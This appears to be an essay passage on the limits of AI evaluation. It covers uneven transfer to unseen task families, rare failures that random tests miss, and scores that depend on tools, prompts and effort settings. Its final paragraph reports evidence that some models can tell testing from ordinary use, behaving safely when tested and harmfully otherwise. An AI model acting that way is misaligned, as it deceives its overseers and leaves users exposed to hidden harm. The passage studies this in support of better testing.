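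Some unseen task families differ more from the training families than others. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, measured the effect of this with simulated business problems, such as deciding how much stock to order. The model has to find the relevant facts and act on them through software tools. A score of 0 matches a fixed default strategy, and 1 is the best possible result with complete information. After training on three families, the model gained 0.56 on new problems from those families and 0.63 on other families of optimization problems. It gained only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of families with a different decision structure or tighter limits on gathering information. Averaging the results across all the unseen families would have hidden this decline.

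Transfer can also be uneven or negative. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on algorithmic tasks, its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9%. When they trained it on algebra, its score on ARC-style puzzles fell from 6.5% to 4.2%. Some of the gains may come from learning the answer format the checker accepts, which the training also rewarded. Training on mathematical families raised one small model's score on the established MATH benchmark by 9.7 points and another's by only 1.1. On GSM8K both gained 0.5 points, less than half the standard error.

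*Gym-V* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that work from images. Training on broad categories of tasks improved results in other categories, while training on geometry made some results worse. Training on one multi-turn game seldom helped much with another and sometimes lowered performance.

The clearest warning comes from robot navigation, not language models. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) trained steering programs on random maps from four generators. The program trained on maps with scattered obstacles and no walls collided in 96.7% of its runs through mazes. Testing it on more maps from its own generator would not have revealed this. A program trained on all four kinds of map succeeded at least 76% of the time on each, but that doesn't show how it would do on a kind it hadn't trained on.

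These researchers all controlled the training. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually don't know what its developer trained it on, and public libraries such as Reasoning Gym are an obvious source of training tasks. Outsiders can instead write a new family after the developer has frozen the model, and keep the generator secret until the test is over. Even then, the family may resemble one that the developer wrote independently. A family can also be held out only once, because the developer can train on it afterwards.

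### Failures too rare to meet

A random test can also miss failures inside the family. If a model fails on a proportion *ε* of the items, the chance that *m* random draws contain no failure is (1 − *ε*)^*m*. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a different Srivastava from the author of BeyondBench, derives how many draws it takes to meet at least one failure with probability 1 − *η* (eta):

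*m* ≥ ln(1/*η*)/*ε*.

A tester needs ln(20)/0.001, or about 3,000, random items to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 items, and about 3 million for a failure that occurs once in a million. So if a model answers 3,000 random items without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000. A business that asks the model 10,000 such questions a day could still get as many as ten wrong answers a day.

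Adapting to the model's replies helps only if failures have something in common. The evaluator that explored the sums around 29 + 59 succeeded because every failure involved two numbers ending in 9. Srivastava considers failures scattered by a random rule, so that one reply gives no clue about the next. If the failure rate is *ε*, *m* questions then have at most an *mε* chance of hitting a failure, however the evaluator chooses them. With 100 questions and a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance is at most 10%.

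A failure can be rare in testing but common in use, as with the shop prices that end in 9. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters little snow in testing but is then bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. Suppose snow appears in one test drive in 1,000, and the tester makes 100 random drives. Probably none of them will involve snow, so a car that always fails in snow will look the same as one that never does. By Srivastava's bound, any method of estimating the owner's risk from those drives will be off by at least 0.22 on average for one of the two cars, on a scale from 0 to 1.

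A random test gives no guarantee about inputs that its generator never produces. A complete lookup table for sums of numbers below 100 would get all 3,000 sums in the test right but fail on every sum of three-digit numbers. Cryptographic results also show that, under standard assumptions, some behaviour can go undetected by every efficient test that uses only a model's replies.

### When failure doesn't show inability

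A low score can also mislead, because scores depend on how the tester presents the task. Shen and colleagues gave a model the same five kinds of optimization problem in three forms. When they wrote a problem out in full, the model scored 0.962. When it had all the facts but had to act step by step through software tools, it scored 0.231, and when it also had to find the facts itself, it scored 0.204. Someone who saw only the last figure might conclude that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

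The tools had exposed a real weakness, though a different one. In one seven-period problem, the model solved each period separately and used 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three. After training through the tools, its score on the hardest form rose to 0.815, while its score on the written problems, already close to perfect, rose only to 0.992. It had mainly learned to gather information and plan ahead.

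The amount of reasoning a tester allows can matter just as much. On the TuringSpace puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.6% at its lowest effort setting and 74.4% at its highest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 29.6% and 33.6% at every setting. How the two models compare therefore depends on the effort setting. Prompts and memory settings have similar effects, and memory settings changed the results on ARC-AGI-3. A failure supports a claim about the model with the tools, prompt and effort setting used in the test. Testers need to try reasonable alternatives before they can say that the model lacks the ability.

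Finally, Srivastava notes evidence that some models can tell testing from ordinary use, and may behave safely during tests and harmfully in ordinary use. If a model does this, its score is accurate only for when it believes it is being tested. New seeds don't help, because a model can recognize the style of a generated puzzle it has never seen.
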